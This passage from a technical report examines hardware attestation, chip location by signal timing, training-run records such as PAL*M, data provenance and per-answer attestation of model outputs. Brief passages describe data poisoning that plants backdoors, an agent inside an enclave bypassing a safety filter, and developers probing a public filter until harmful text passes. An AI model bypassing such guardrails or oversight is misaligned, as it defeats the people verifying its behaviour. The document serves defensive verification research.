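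In an April 2026 talk, Sardar presented attestation after the handshake as the way to mitigate relays, because the connection's final keys exist by then and the evidence can depend on them. His group was still carrying out a thorough formal analysis of this proposal. Attesting after the handshake also creates a gap between opening the connection and checking the quote. If the hospital's software sends the patient record during that gap, the record has already been sent when a check fails. At a meeting of IETF's *SEAT* group in November 2025, Paul Wouters doubted that formal analysis could show how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation had succeeded.

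Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this gap with TLSLatch, described in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. TLSLatch attests that the server's temporary contribution to the connection's keys came from inside the protected virtual machine, and it holds back outbound traffic until the check succeeds. It requires no changes to applications or TLS libraries.

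*TEE Anchor* (2026) instead has an organisation endorse its own machines, which is direct evidence for the ownership claim. The paper argues that a connection to a trustworthy organisation's machine is safe from diversion and relay, because outsiders cannot physically attack that machine. It rates existing defences more highly than Sardar's group does, and counts designs that bind the server's certificate as robust. The endorsement helps against outsiders but does little against the organisation itself. The hospital would know whom to hold responsible, but a regulator who distrusts the operator could not take its endorsement as proof.

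### Locating a chip by signal timing

No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is near. A verifier can have a landmark, which is a server at a known location, send the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its protected key, and the landmark measures the time until the signature returns.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so if a signal takes 1 ms to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 150 km away. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 100 km. A cautious verifier uses the vacuum limit, because an operator could send part of the signal by radio, which is almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

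The chip also needs time to sign. If T is the measured round trip, p the signing time and v the speed of the signal, the greatest possible distance is:

d = v × (T − p) / 2

Suppose a landmark measures a response time of 6 ms, and the location test subtracts 5 ms for signing. The remaining 1 ms puts the chip within 150 km. But if the chip signs in 1 ms, the signal had 5 ms to travel and the chip could be 750 km away. Without a reliable minimum for the signing time, the test should subtract nothing, which gives a limit of 900 km. A location test therefore works best with a very fast signature. A full Intel quote is a poor choice because it has to pass through a separate signing enclave.

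Network delay makes the estimate less precise but can't make a distant chip appear nearby. Congestion and indirect cable routes lengthen the round trip, so a chip next door to the landmark might take 40 ms to reply. That reply would show only that the chip was within 6,000 km. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes some of this delay. An operator who deliberately adds delay weakens its own evidence that the chip is nearby and can't use the slow reply to prove that the chip is far away.

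A relay cannot make the chip appear closer either, as long as the chip's key stays secret. If the operator places a relay server beside the Frankfurt landmark while the chip is 2,000 km away, the relay has to forward the nonce to the chip for signing, and the round trip takes at least 13.3 ms. If the operator has extracted the key, however, a server beside the landmark can sign the nonce and reply at once. The hospital also has to check that the same chip passed the timing test and signed the quote. Otherwise the operator could keep one chip in Frankfurt to answer location tests and do the work on another chip elsewhere.

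Dishonest landmarks are more dangerous because they can make the distance look smaller. A landmark could report a shorter time than it measured, lie about its own location, or give the operator the nonce before starting the clock. Measurements from honest landmarks may not reveal the lie. Suppose the chip is 3,000 km from both Frankfurt and Paris, and a dishonest landmark in Frankfurt reports a 1 ms round trip. An honest landmark in Paris measures 40 ms, which doesn't contradict the false report because it is consistent with any location within 6,000 km of Paris, including Frankfurt. A verifier would do better to require short round trips from several landmarks near the claimed site, run by organisations unlikely to collude.

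Even if no one tampers with it, a timing test can only place a chip within a large area. A 150 km radius around a landmark in Singapore includes data centres across the strait in Malaysia. The test may therefore support a claim about the chip's region, but showing that the chip is in a particular building requires an inspection. The result is also valid only for the moment of the test, so the verifier has to repeat the test in case someone moves the chip.

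### Registers, custody and the proposed US law

Inspection and timing are most useful with a register that links each chip's identity to an owner and a site. Chip makers already have part of this information because they certify their chips' keys. Their records establish that the hardware is genuine, but they were not designed to track it through resale. According to Sardar's group, one of the main questions participants have raised in the IETF discussions is how a customer should obtain the chips' legitimate identities.

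A custody record would start with the manufacturer's sale and add an entry, signed by the seller and the buyer, each time the chip changes hands. When the chip arrives, an inspector would ask the server to sign a nonce and would match the chip's identity to a rack. The inspector would need a direct connection to the server, since a machine in the rack could otherwise forward the request to a chip elsewhere. Later entries would cover repairs, moves and scrapping. If an owner sells a chip without reporting the sale, the record becomes wrong even though the chip's signatures remain valid. Regular inspections and timing tests can catch some of these errors.

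NVIDIA said in December 2025 that it was building optional software for monitoring fleets of GPUs. The software could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. Data centre operators install it themselves. It could help an honest operator keep track of its chips and show a customer roughly where they are, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. Customers would also have to trust NVIDIA for both the chip's key and the servers used to locate it.

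The Chip Security Act, a bill that US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a location verification mechanism before export. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose this requirement. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to another place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

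NVIDIA objects to compulsory controls on chips mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 it argued that back doors and "kill switches" would give hackers and hostile states a way to attack the hardware, and said that its chips contain neither. This objection doesn't apply to timing tests of location, which need no kill switch because the chip only has to sign a number. But the bill also called for a study of further security mechanisms, so NVIDIA's concern about where the requirement might lead is reasonable. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to object, since China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip.

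Smugglers can disconnect their chips from the internet, but a registered chip that stops replying at least gives an inspector a reason to look for it. A missing reply does not prove smuggling, because some legitimate data centres are also offline for security reasons. The rule would also not affect chips that left the country before it took effect, unless their owners agreed to update them.

### Why valid records cannot rule out other work

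All of this evidence supports the claim that a particular registered machine took part in producing a particular output. An inspector enforcing a limit on training also needs evidence that no relevant work ran outside the records. Valid records cannot establish this, however many the operator supplies.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 AI chips at a site. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so over a 30-day month the site has 1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 chip-hours. The operator's attested records account for 612,000. If the operator declares all its chips, the inspector can see a gap of 108,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 150 chips running all month.

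| | Chips on site | Chips declared | Declared chip-hours | Attested chip-hours | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator declares every chip | 1,000 | 1,000 | 720,000 | 612,000 | 108,000 |
| Operator hides 150 chips | 1,000 | 850 | 612,000 | 612,000 | 0 |

The gap in the first row does not prove cheating, because chips may have been idle or under repair, and the inspector would ask for evidence of this. In the second row the operator declares only 850 chips and the gap disappears, although the same 150 chips are still on site and can be used for anything. Every attested record is genuine in both cases. The inspector can tell the two cases apart only with an inventory that does not come from the operator, such as the manufacturer's sales records. If those show 1,000 chips delivered to the site, the gap of 108,000 chip-hours reappears.

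Sales records also have gaps. If the operator bought another 200 chips through a smuggler, it would gain 144,000 chip-hours a month that appear in neither its attestations nor the manufacturer's record of its purchases. An inspector could count the racks or compare the site's electricity use with its declared chips, but both methods work only at sites the inspector knows about.

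## How can model weights be tied to their training data and training run?

Answering the hospital's question about training data requires a different kind of record, because the model's training may have finished months earlier on other machines. Suppose the operator says that a developer made its model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 50,000 clinical notes from an approved collection. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset.) The hash of the finished weights cannot confirm this. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can reconstruct the training history afterwards, so the only authoritative account is one recorded during the run.

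PAL\*M uses trusted hardware to issue property attestations, which are signed statements that a named operation, such as training, produced given outputs from given inputs. Chantasantitam and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, Aalto University and KTH, published it in January 2026 and describe it as the first framework of its kind for large generative models.

### What PAL\*M records

In the example, the developer's training machine is the prover. The developer's engineers could be the initiator, who requests the fine-tuning. The hospital could be the verifier, and it never needs to contact the prover. The verifier gets its reference values from trusted authorities such as Intel and NVIDIA, and the body that approved the clinical notes could publish the dataset's hash. The hospital sees only hashes, so the developer doesn't have to disclose the notes or the weights.

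| Operation | Inputs that PAL\*M hashes | Output that it hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Original dataset | Cleaned dataset |
| Dataset statistics | Dataset | Distribution of an attribute, such as word length |
| Training | Dataset, model architecture, training settings, tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads) | Trained weights |
| Fine-tuning | Starting model, tokenizer, training settings, type of operation, new dataset | Fine-tuned weights |

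Matching hashes link these records. If the cleaned dataset in the preprocessing record has the same hash as the dataset in the fine-tuning record, the developer fine-tuned the model on the output of that preprocessing. The fine-tuning record also contains the hash of the starting model, which leads to that model's own training record if its maker produced one. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which found that information about models' origins was often incomplete and rarely signed. The hospital could therefore confirm the fine-tuning on clinical notes but still have no attested evidence about the far larger dataset used to train Llama.

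The operation runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine that has sole use of an H100 GPU in confidential mode:

1. The initiator sends the name of the operation, a challenge, and the inputs or the addresses from which to download them. The host saves everything to disk.
2. The virtual machine reads the inputs, hashes them and runs the operation on the CPU and GPU.
3. It hashes the outputs and collects the GPU's attestation.
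4. It places the operation's name, the challenge and the hashes in the report data, presumably condensed into a single hash so that they fit, and requests a quote.
5. The initiator receives the quote, along with the outputs if they are not confidential, and passes them to the verifier.

Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp. It cannot be the hospital's own nonce, because the hospital may not have known about the model when training began. After the usual checks of the quote, the hospital compares the dataset and model hashes with their reference values.

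The developer can be the adversary who controls the host, and could load a virtual machine with a backdoor that reports false hashes. But the quote would contain that machine's measurement, which would not match the audited one. If the developer assigned the machine an ordinary GPU, the GPU's attestation would be missing. The design requires trust in Intel's processor and TDX module and in NVIDIA's GPU. It does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing or power use.

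### Hashing data that stays on disk

A small dataset fits in the virtual machine's protected memory, where the host cannot alter it, so the program can hash it once and then train on it. Datasets for language models are often too large for this. The Pile, a public text collection, is more than 800 GB, while the virtual machine in the PAL\*M tests had 128 GB of memory. Training software therefore usually leaves the data on disk and reads each record when it needs it. It reads the records in random order because this tends to produce a better model.

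An ordinary hash of the training data does not work well. If the program hashes the whole file before training, the host can change a record after it is hashed but before the program reads it for training. If the program instead hashes the records one after another as it reads them, the hash depends on their random order. Two honest runs on the same data would then give different hashes, so the verifier would have no reference value to compare them with.

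PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, a tool that Clarke, Devadas and colleagues introduced in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (2003). A multiset is a collection in which order is irrelevant but repeats count. The version in PAL\*M multiplies one number for each record:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^m(b)

Here M is the multiset of records, h turns a record b into a number in a finite field, m(b) is how many times b occurs in M, and ∏ means multiplying over each distinct record. In the simplest finite fields, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number.

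Suppose the prime is 11 and three records have the values 3, 5 and 7. Multiplying 3 by 5 gives 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, and 4 × 7 = 28 leaves 6. In reverse order, 7 × 5 = 35 leaves 2, and 2 × 3 is again 6. Any order gives 6, so the program can update a single running value while it reads the records in random order. If the host replaces the record that has the value 5 with one that has the value 6, the result changes from 6 to 5, and the verifier notices.

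With such a small prime, a cheat could easily find other records that also give 6, such as ones worth 1, 2 and 3. PAL\*M uses a prime more than 600 digits long. Its security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which means finding the power to which one number must be raised to give another, modulo that prime. Nobody knows a practical way to do this on ordinary computers for well-chosen primes of that size.

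However, ignoring order lets the host rearrange the training data undetected. Suppose the program requests record 2 and the host returns record 3, then the program requests record 3 and the host returns record 2. The program has still read the right records, so the product is unchanged. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that reordering can affect a model's characteristics, including its fairness. Their program therefore hashes each record together with the index it requested. Record 3 hashed with index 2 gives a different value from record 3 hashed with index 3, so the swap changes the product.

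The index stops the host from reordering records, but the hash still does not show the order the training program chose, because any complete shuffle gives the same product. To check that order, a verifier needs the random seed used for the shuffle, which would have to be among the recorded training settings.

The method also requires the program to read every record exactly once. In the toy case, reading the record worth 5 twice gives 8 instead of 6. For operations that use only part of a dataset, the researchers suggest a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that can confirm individual records but takes more work per record. If the approving body has published only an ordinary hash of the clinical notes, PAL\*M can read the notes once, compute both kinds of hash and attest that they describe the same data.

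### How much time the record adds

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each test five times on a server with one H100. The baseline was the same confidential virtual machine without PAL\*M's measurements, so the results don't include the overhead of confidential computing itself. The training test used GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, and BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels.

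| Task | Baseline (minutes) | With PAL\*M (minutes) | Increase over baseline | Percentage in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in memory | 401.60 | 401.65 | 0.01% | 0.014% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 | 425.03 | 5.9% | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.07 | 261.74 | 1.4% | 1.40% |
| Dataset statistics, data on disk | 331.73 | 576.97 | 73.9% | 42.50% |
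| Preprocessing 1% of BookCorpus, data on disk | 3.94 | 6.31 | 60.4% | 37.64% |

The paper's percentages are lower because they give the added time as a share of the total, including PAL\*M's own work. This hardly changes the figures for training but makes the overhead of data preparation look much smaller than it was. It also affects the paper's main claim, an overhead below 11% for common operations. With the data on disk, testing Llama on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, took 8.78 minutes instead of 7.80, an increase of 12.6%. The paper's own figure for this test, 11.24%, is also above 11%.

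The relative overhead varies because hashing a record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the program does with it afterwards. The computation itself took 43 milliseconds per record for GPT-2 and 311 for Llama, but less than four for collecting statistics. Hashing should therefore add proportionally less time as models grow. At the rate measured for GPT-2, whose records were 1,024 tokens long, hashing a trillion tokens would take one processor core about 660 hours, and a developer could divide the work among many cores. Developers need to attest the preprocessing only once for each dataset, however many models they train on it. In one test, a multiset hash based on elliptic curves nearly halved the hashing time, but the version used is safe only for public data because its timing depends on the input.

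These results make overhead a poor reason to refuse a training record. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the fine-tuning used about 52,000 short examples and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The tests show that the method works on one GPU, but companies train their largest models at a far larger scale.

### What the formal verification covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that, like ProVerif, searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. They covered all four combinations of data in memory or on disk and public or secret outputs. They used Tamarin to confirm that the protocol does not reveal the signing keys and that a verifier accepts a quote only if the named virtual machine started. In the model, an accepted output also always comes from performing the named operation on the named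 inputs.

For data on disk, the researchers' Tamarin analysis assumed that two runs with equal multiset hashes had read the same records in the same order. This is reasonable in the model, where the program reads the records in sequence, but false for a program that shuffles them. The researchers justified the assumption with a proof by hand, which shows more narrowly that if the final hash matches the dataset's, the host must have returned the correct record for every index, unless it found two collections with the same hash. This narrower result holds even when the program shuffles the records.

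The model also treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit, so it doesn't cover the case where the host reassigns the GPU. It represents an operation as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, which real training usually doesn't do. The proof also doesn't cover the Python code that hashes the records. The verification is good evidence that a dishonest host can't cheat by altering messages, but the hospital still needs someone to audit the program.

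### A controlled platform instead of trusted hardware

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, January 2026) replaces the trusted chip with a trusted training service. The platform, developed at Ghent University, itself writes an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the datasets, settings and software behind a model. Developers often document their models in "model cards", but they write these themselves, and nobody outside can check them.

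A developer uploads a dataset, a model and training settings but cannot run any code. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container, an isolated software environment. It then hashes the inputs, the trained model, the logs and the results, and signs the bill of materials and a separate record of the training step. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash.

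In tests on one machine with a consumer GPU, AIBoMGen took about 0.4 seconds to generate the record, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Its restrictions on developers are a much bigger drawback than this delay, because the prototype supports only simple classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework. The restrictions are necessary because a developer who could run code on the platform could falsify the record. A company that writes its own training software, as developers of large language models do, could not use AIBoMGen without major changes.

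The hospital has to trust whoever runs the platform. If the developer runs it, the bill of materials is another signed statement from an interested party. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the service, which would make the record much more credible. Even an honest platform could sign false records if an attacker stole its key or escaped from the container. The researchers propose adding a TEE later, which would protect against some of these attacks and might let developers run more of their own code. Hardware attestation suits a large developer better, but a controlled platform could suit a regulator that certifies small medical models and can run the service itself.

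### Why a second run may give different weights

If anyone could repeat a training run and get identical weights, the hospital would need neither a trusted chip nor a trusted platform. An auditor could follow the recorded procedure and compare the hashes, as programmers do to check that a program came from its published source code.

Ordinary training does not allow this check. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

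GPUs make these additions in parallel. According to *DASH* (2026), the usual fast method for one part of training has groups of threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, so the order of addition varies between runs. The order also depends on how the developer divides the work among GPUs, according to *CertiSum* (2026). Each difference is tiny, but training repeats the process over millions of steps. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that two runs with the same configuration can produce "meaningfully different models".

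Developers can make training reproducible by fixing the order of the additions, though this usually slows training. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far in calling training "inherently non-reproducible". *DASH* describes such deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* says that DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic from end to end.

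A training run can repeat perfectly on one type of GPU and still give different results on another, which is a problem for an auditor with different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) addresses this with a training run designed for outside checks. Its tools let people audit any step on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple's chips. Repeating a whole run still takes about as much computation as the original, and the auditor needs the training data, which the developer of a medical model could rarely hand over.

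For most models, then, a training record can show that a certain program read certain data and produced these weights, but the hospital can't confirm this by rerunning the training and getting the same weights. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest relying less on attestation. Auditors could rerun the steps that repeat exactly, such as preprocessing, and use the signed record only for the training itself.

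### Training across many machines

PAL\*M's multiset hash should extend easily to training on several machines, because the verifier can multiply the machines' results. In the toy case, one machine reads the records worth 3 and 5 and reports 4, another reads the remaining record and reports 7, and the verifier combines the two results to get 6 again.

But the combined hash covers only the data. The machines also exchange corrections to the weights throughout training, and a corrupted machine could read the right records but send the others false corrections. The verifier would need to know that every machine ran the audited program and that nobody tampered with the traffic between them. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave this problem to future work, so PAL\*M does not yet cover the way companies train their largest models.

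*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need trusted hardware. A program that runs beside the training records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, together with hashes of the data. It signs these entries in a chain and replays some of the updates at random to check that they followed the declared procedure. Liu and Sharma tested the method on several machines, with language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the reference run with a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The record can also show whether a particular document was in the training data, which PAL\*M's single hash cannot.

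Random replay is much better at catching widespread cheating than at catching a single false update. If the program replays each update with a probability of 1%, a developer who falsifies 300 updates has about a 5% chance of escaping every check, but one who falsifies a single update has a 99% chance. The practical version also uses an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own machine, and it assumes the developer can't alter or imitate that program. This is weaker protection than a key inside a chip. Cryptographic proofs of training would avoid this assumption, but Liu and Sharma consider existing ones too slow for practical use.

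### What happened to the data before the first hash

A hash identifies a dataset's bytes, but it contains no information about who wrote the data, whether the developer had a right to use it, or whether it is true. If someone adds forged notes to the clinical collection before anyone hashes it, PAL\*M will produce a valid record of training on them. AIBoMGen has the same weakness, and Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that it would not detect poisoned data in a valid format.

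A small amount of bad data may be enough to compromise a model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that an attacker could poison datasets collected from the web for $60, and another study in which corrupting 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in a model. For the 50,000 notes, that would be five, but the study tested a different kind of training, so the figure may not apply here.

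Data can also change without malice. Cesarano and Monperrus describe suppliers that change how they clean their data, and web crawl operators that change how they remove duplicates, without notifying the people who use the results. Unless somebody records the state of each source when the data is collected, a later hash will identify the dataset but nobody will be able to explain its makeup. Labels add further uncertainty because they depend on who the annotators were and what instructions they followed.

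The best available remedy is for sources to sign their data before the developer receives them. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to do this. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a standard for signed records of where media came from. A publisher can attach a signed credential with a hash to a dataset. If the dataset has many files, one credential can list them all, and each file can also have its own. The developer's credential for a trained model then lists the dataset as an ingredient, and a fine-tuned model's credential lists both the starting model and the new data. C2PA also allows a model's credential to include an attestation of the software and devices that produced the model, so the credential could include a record like PAL\*M's.

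Each hospital in the approved collection could sign the clinical notes it contributes. A developer who added forged notes would have to leave them unsigned or forge a hospital's signature. The signature shows who supplied a note and that nobody has changed it since, but the hospital could still have made a mistake or lied. Vandendriessche and colleagues propose recording licences and patients' consent in the bill of materials, but these records could also be mistaken or false, so somebody would have to check them.

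Signed credentials work best for small datasets from known institutions. A developer that collects billions of web pages will find few with credentials, and its own signature on the collection shows only what it collected. For such datasets, people have to inspect the contents, and they may find problems only after training.

A training record is still useful at that point. If the developers who used LAION-5B had kept linked records, anyone could have searched them for the dataset's hash after the Stanford researchers reported what was in it. But a developer who had filtered the dataset or used only part of it would have recorded a different hash, so the search would also need preprocessing records that connect each version to the original.

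## How can a single output be tied to the weights that produced it?

A training record ends with the hash of the finished weights. To connect that record to the disputed dose, the hospital needs a second record, made while the server was answering, that contains the hashes of both the weights and the answer. If the weight hashes in the two records match, the hospital can trace the answer back to the training run.

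### What the record has to contain

The serving program runs inside the confidential virtual machine and handles the question, the weights and the answer, so it can hash each of them. It combines the hashes into a single hash, puts that hash in the report data and requests a quote. The hospital receives the quote with the full list of hashes. A complete record would cover six items.

| Item | What the operator could do if the record left it out |
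|---|---|
| Prompt | Present the answer as a reply to a different question |
| Weights | Use a cheaper model |
| Tokenizer | Change how the model reads the same text |
| Generation settings | Make the model choose its words more randomly |
| Answer | Attach the quote to another answer |
| Nonce | Reuse an old record |

For a single answer, Chantasantitam and colleagues hash the question, the model, the tokenizer and the response, and add the GPU's attestation. Their definition does not list the generation settings. The measurement of the program covers these settings if they are fixed in the program, but if the operator can change them for each request, the program needs to hash them too.

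The prompt is harder to check because operators usually put their own instructions in front of a customer's question, and these can change the answer as much as the question does. If the program hashes the combined text, the record covers everything the model read, but the hospital cannot recompute the hash without knowing the instructions. Hashing the two parts separately would let the hospital check its own question and a regulator check the instructions.

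### A quote for every answer, or one for a session

The server can request a new quote for every answer, or it can request one quote at the start of a session and use it to authenticate a signing key. In the second design, the serving program creates a key pair inside the virtual machine and puts hashes of the public key and the weights in the report data. It then signs each answer's record with the private key. The hospital checks the quote once, and after that it only has to check ordinary signatures, which takes very little time.

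A new quote for every answer provides limited extra assurance, because its software measurements still date from start-up. The main advantage is that the server has no session key for an attacker to steal. An attacker with that key could sign false answers on any machine for as long as the hospital accepted it. Short sessions limit the damage. The program should also number the answers it signs, so that the operator can't drop one unnoticed.

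### What PAL\*M's tests measured

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested answer attestation with Llama-3.1-8B on the same H100 server they used for training. One test attested the answer to a single question. The other simulated a chat of 50 questions and attested the whole history with one quote. Neither test used a session key to sign individual answers.

| | Single answer | Session of 50 questions |
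|---|---|---|
| Time without PAL\*M's measurements | 14.54 s | 227.02 s |
| Time with them | 43.31 s | 256.19 s |
| Increase over baseline | 198% | 12.8% |
| Part spent hashing | 27.17 s | 28.25 s |
| Part spent on the CPU's quote and the GPU's attestation | 0.75 s | 0.92 s |

(The paper's percentages, 66.43% and 11.39%, are again shares of the total time.)

Attesting one answer nearly tripled the time needed to produce it, but the quote added less than a second. Almost all the rest was hashing, and since the questions and answers are short, most of the hashing time must have been spent on the 15 GB of weights. Results for two smaller models support this. Hashing took 16.27 seconds for Gemma-3-4B (8 GB) and 14.59 seconds for Phi-4-Mini (7.15 GB). In all three cases, the program processed about half a gigabyte per second. At that rate, a 400 GB model would need about 13 minutes of hashing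 before each answer.

The session test spread the added time over 50 questions, which reduced it to about 0.6 seconds per question. But one hash covers the entire history, so to prove any answer but the last to a regulator, the hospital would have to hand over the whole conversation, which might include other patients' details.

### Hashing the weights only once

An operator can avoid most of the delay by hashing the weights when the server loads them and reusing that hash in every record. PAL\*M does this for datasets that fit in the virtual machine's protected memory. But weights end up in the GPU's memory, so the hospital has to assume more.

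Suppose the server loads the model on Monday and answers the hospital on Friday. The hospital assumes that the GPU used the same weights on Friday that the program hashed on Monday. For this to be true, the program must have hashed the copy it sent to the GPU. If the program read the file from disk once to hash it and again to load it, the host could have supplied different weights the second time. The GPU's confidential mode must also have kept the host out of the GPU's memory until Friday.

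The serving program must not have changed the weights. Some programs switch between several models to share a GPU, or load small sets of added weights for particular customers. Such a program must hash every model and every set of added weights, and record which ones it used for each answer.

Hashing the weights when they are loaded seems a sensible compromise on a server with one fixed model. The hospital already relies on the GPU's isolation to protect the computation, so it doesn't have to trust any new company or component. Repeating the hash for every answer would still require trusting that isolation, because someone could change the weights between the hash and the computation. On a server that switches models, the hospital relies on much more complicated software, and an auditor should read the code that does the switching.

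### Testing whether false records fail

In Sokolov's 2026 experiment, a signed quote covered a logged outcome, a nonce and a model measurement. He tested what happens when part of such a record is false by running four cases through a small checking program.

| Case | What the check found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model measurement, fresh nonce | The signature was valid and the registers matched their reference values | Attested |
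| Swapped model measurement | The signature was valid but the registers did not match | Contested |
| Old quote replayed against a new nonce | The nonce did not match | Expired |
| Forged outcome presented with a genuine quote | The quote did not cover that outcome | Rejected |

The swapped measurement is the most important case for the hospital, because it exposes a substitution that a signed log alone would not reveal. However, the experiment is weak evidence about real systems. Sokolov emulated the security chip, used a stand-in for the model's hash and a synthetic log record, and did not have his checking program examine a manufacturer's certificates. The four results are what working hashes and signatures should produce. The experiment did not test the harder problem of ensuring that the value in the register is the hash of the weights that produced the answer.

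### Linking an answer to an audited model

A matching hash tells the hospital that the operator used a particular file of weights, but not whether the model is any good. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to link each answer to the results of a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. Their design has three stages:

1. In an optional preparation stage, a TEE makes a quantized copy of the developer's model and attests the hashes of both versions.
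2. In the audit, the developer sends the encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. The TEE runs the tests and publishes the score in a transparency log with an attestation of the model's and the audit's hashes. The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them, and the auditor never sees the weights.
3. When the model goes into use, another TEE downloads the published attestations and hashes the weights that the developer loads. It shuts down if the hash is wrong. Otherwise it answers questions, and attests each answer together with the question, the hash of the weights and the audit score.

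Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype without a GPU on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights reduced to four bits each, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model generated 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. At those speeds, a 300-token answer would take almost three minutes instead of 1.5 seconds.

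The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a factor of about 48. The paper reports a factor of 21.7, but by its own figures that compares the GPU with a CPU running without an enclave. Most of the slowdown came from using a CPU, not from the enclave. With the same number of CPU cores and no enclave, the model generated 2.04 tokens per second, only about 11% more than in the enclave. The results for confidential GPUs suggest that a newer version could be much faster. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with GPUs to have an overhead as small as a factor of five, but they did not build one.

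The design has other gaps. The hospital has to trust Amazon, which provides both the TEE and the cloud service. The published protocols leave out the protection against replayed records that a real service would need. According to the text, the attestation covers the audit score, but the pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and the test without the score, so a developer who followed it would publish a score that somebody could alter.

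The preparation stage needs care because it lets a developer audit the compressed model and serve the full one. Schnabl and colleagues consider this audit a valid approximation, but in their tests the compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of exam questions correctly and the full model 58.9%. Different limits on text length in the two runs explain part of the gap. A score for one version is evidence about the other, but the hospital should check which version the auditor tested. Even a score for the model that was served measures average performance on the benchmark and doesn't establish that the dose was correct.

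### Showing that a safety filter ran

The operator may also have promised that a filter, or guardrail, checks every answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a record to support this promise. The guardrail is open source, so anyone can read it and compute its measurement. It runs in a TEE as part of a wrapper program that handles all text going into and out of an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as web search). The developer loads the agent afterwards and can keep it secret. For each request, the TEE attests the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and response.

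Jin and colleagues also used Nitro Enclaves. They tried two filters with OpenClaw, an open-source agent: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra time for responses and filtering in the TEE | 25% to 38% |
| Time to produce one attestation | 98 milliseconds |
| Time to verify it | 5 milliseconds |
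| Cost of the server per hour | $0.192, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server |
| Simulated tampering detected | All 10 changes to the filter's code, and all 100 changes each to the attestation and the response |

Each attestation takes a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to produce a new one for every answer in a chat. The higher server cost would matter more to a small developer. Servers cost more mainly because the enclave has to keep its whole operating system and software in memory.

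A filter that always runs can still miss a lot of unsafe text. In these tests, Llama Guard identified only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the text it flagged was safe. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can test harmful wordings until one passes. Jin and colleagues say that developers should not advertise the record as proof of safety.

The secret agent is another weakness because the TEE does not measure it. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the filter and the measurement would still be correct. The researchers suggest that the wrapper should accept only prompts from the developer, and no executable code.

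Proof-of-guardrail also provides almost no evidence for the weights claim. In the experiments, the agent sent its requests to GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the wrapper got Llama Guard's verdicts the same way. The attested program can check that it has reached the genuine service but can't measure the weights there. The hospital would know the wrapper had requested a verdict and applied its rules, but would have to trust other companies about which models wrote the answer and judged it. To support both claims, an operator would need to run the filter and the models inside attested hardware.

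### What the record means when answers are random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the model answers the hospital's question with 5 mg in 95 runs out of 100 and with 50 mg in the other five. If the hospital received the 50 mg answer, the record for it would be just as valid as a record for the 5 mg answer. It would show that this answer came from a server in this attested state, with these weights, but not that the model would give the same answer again.

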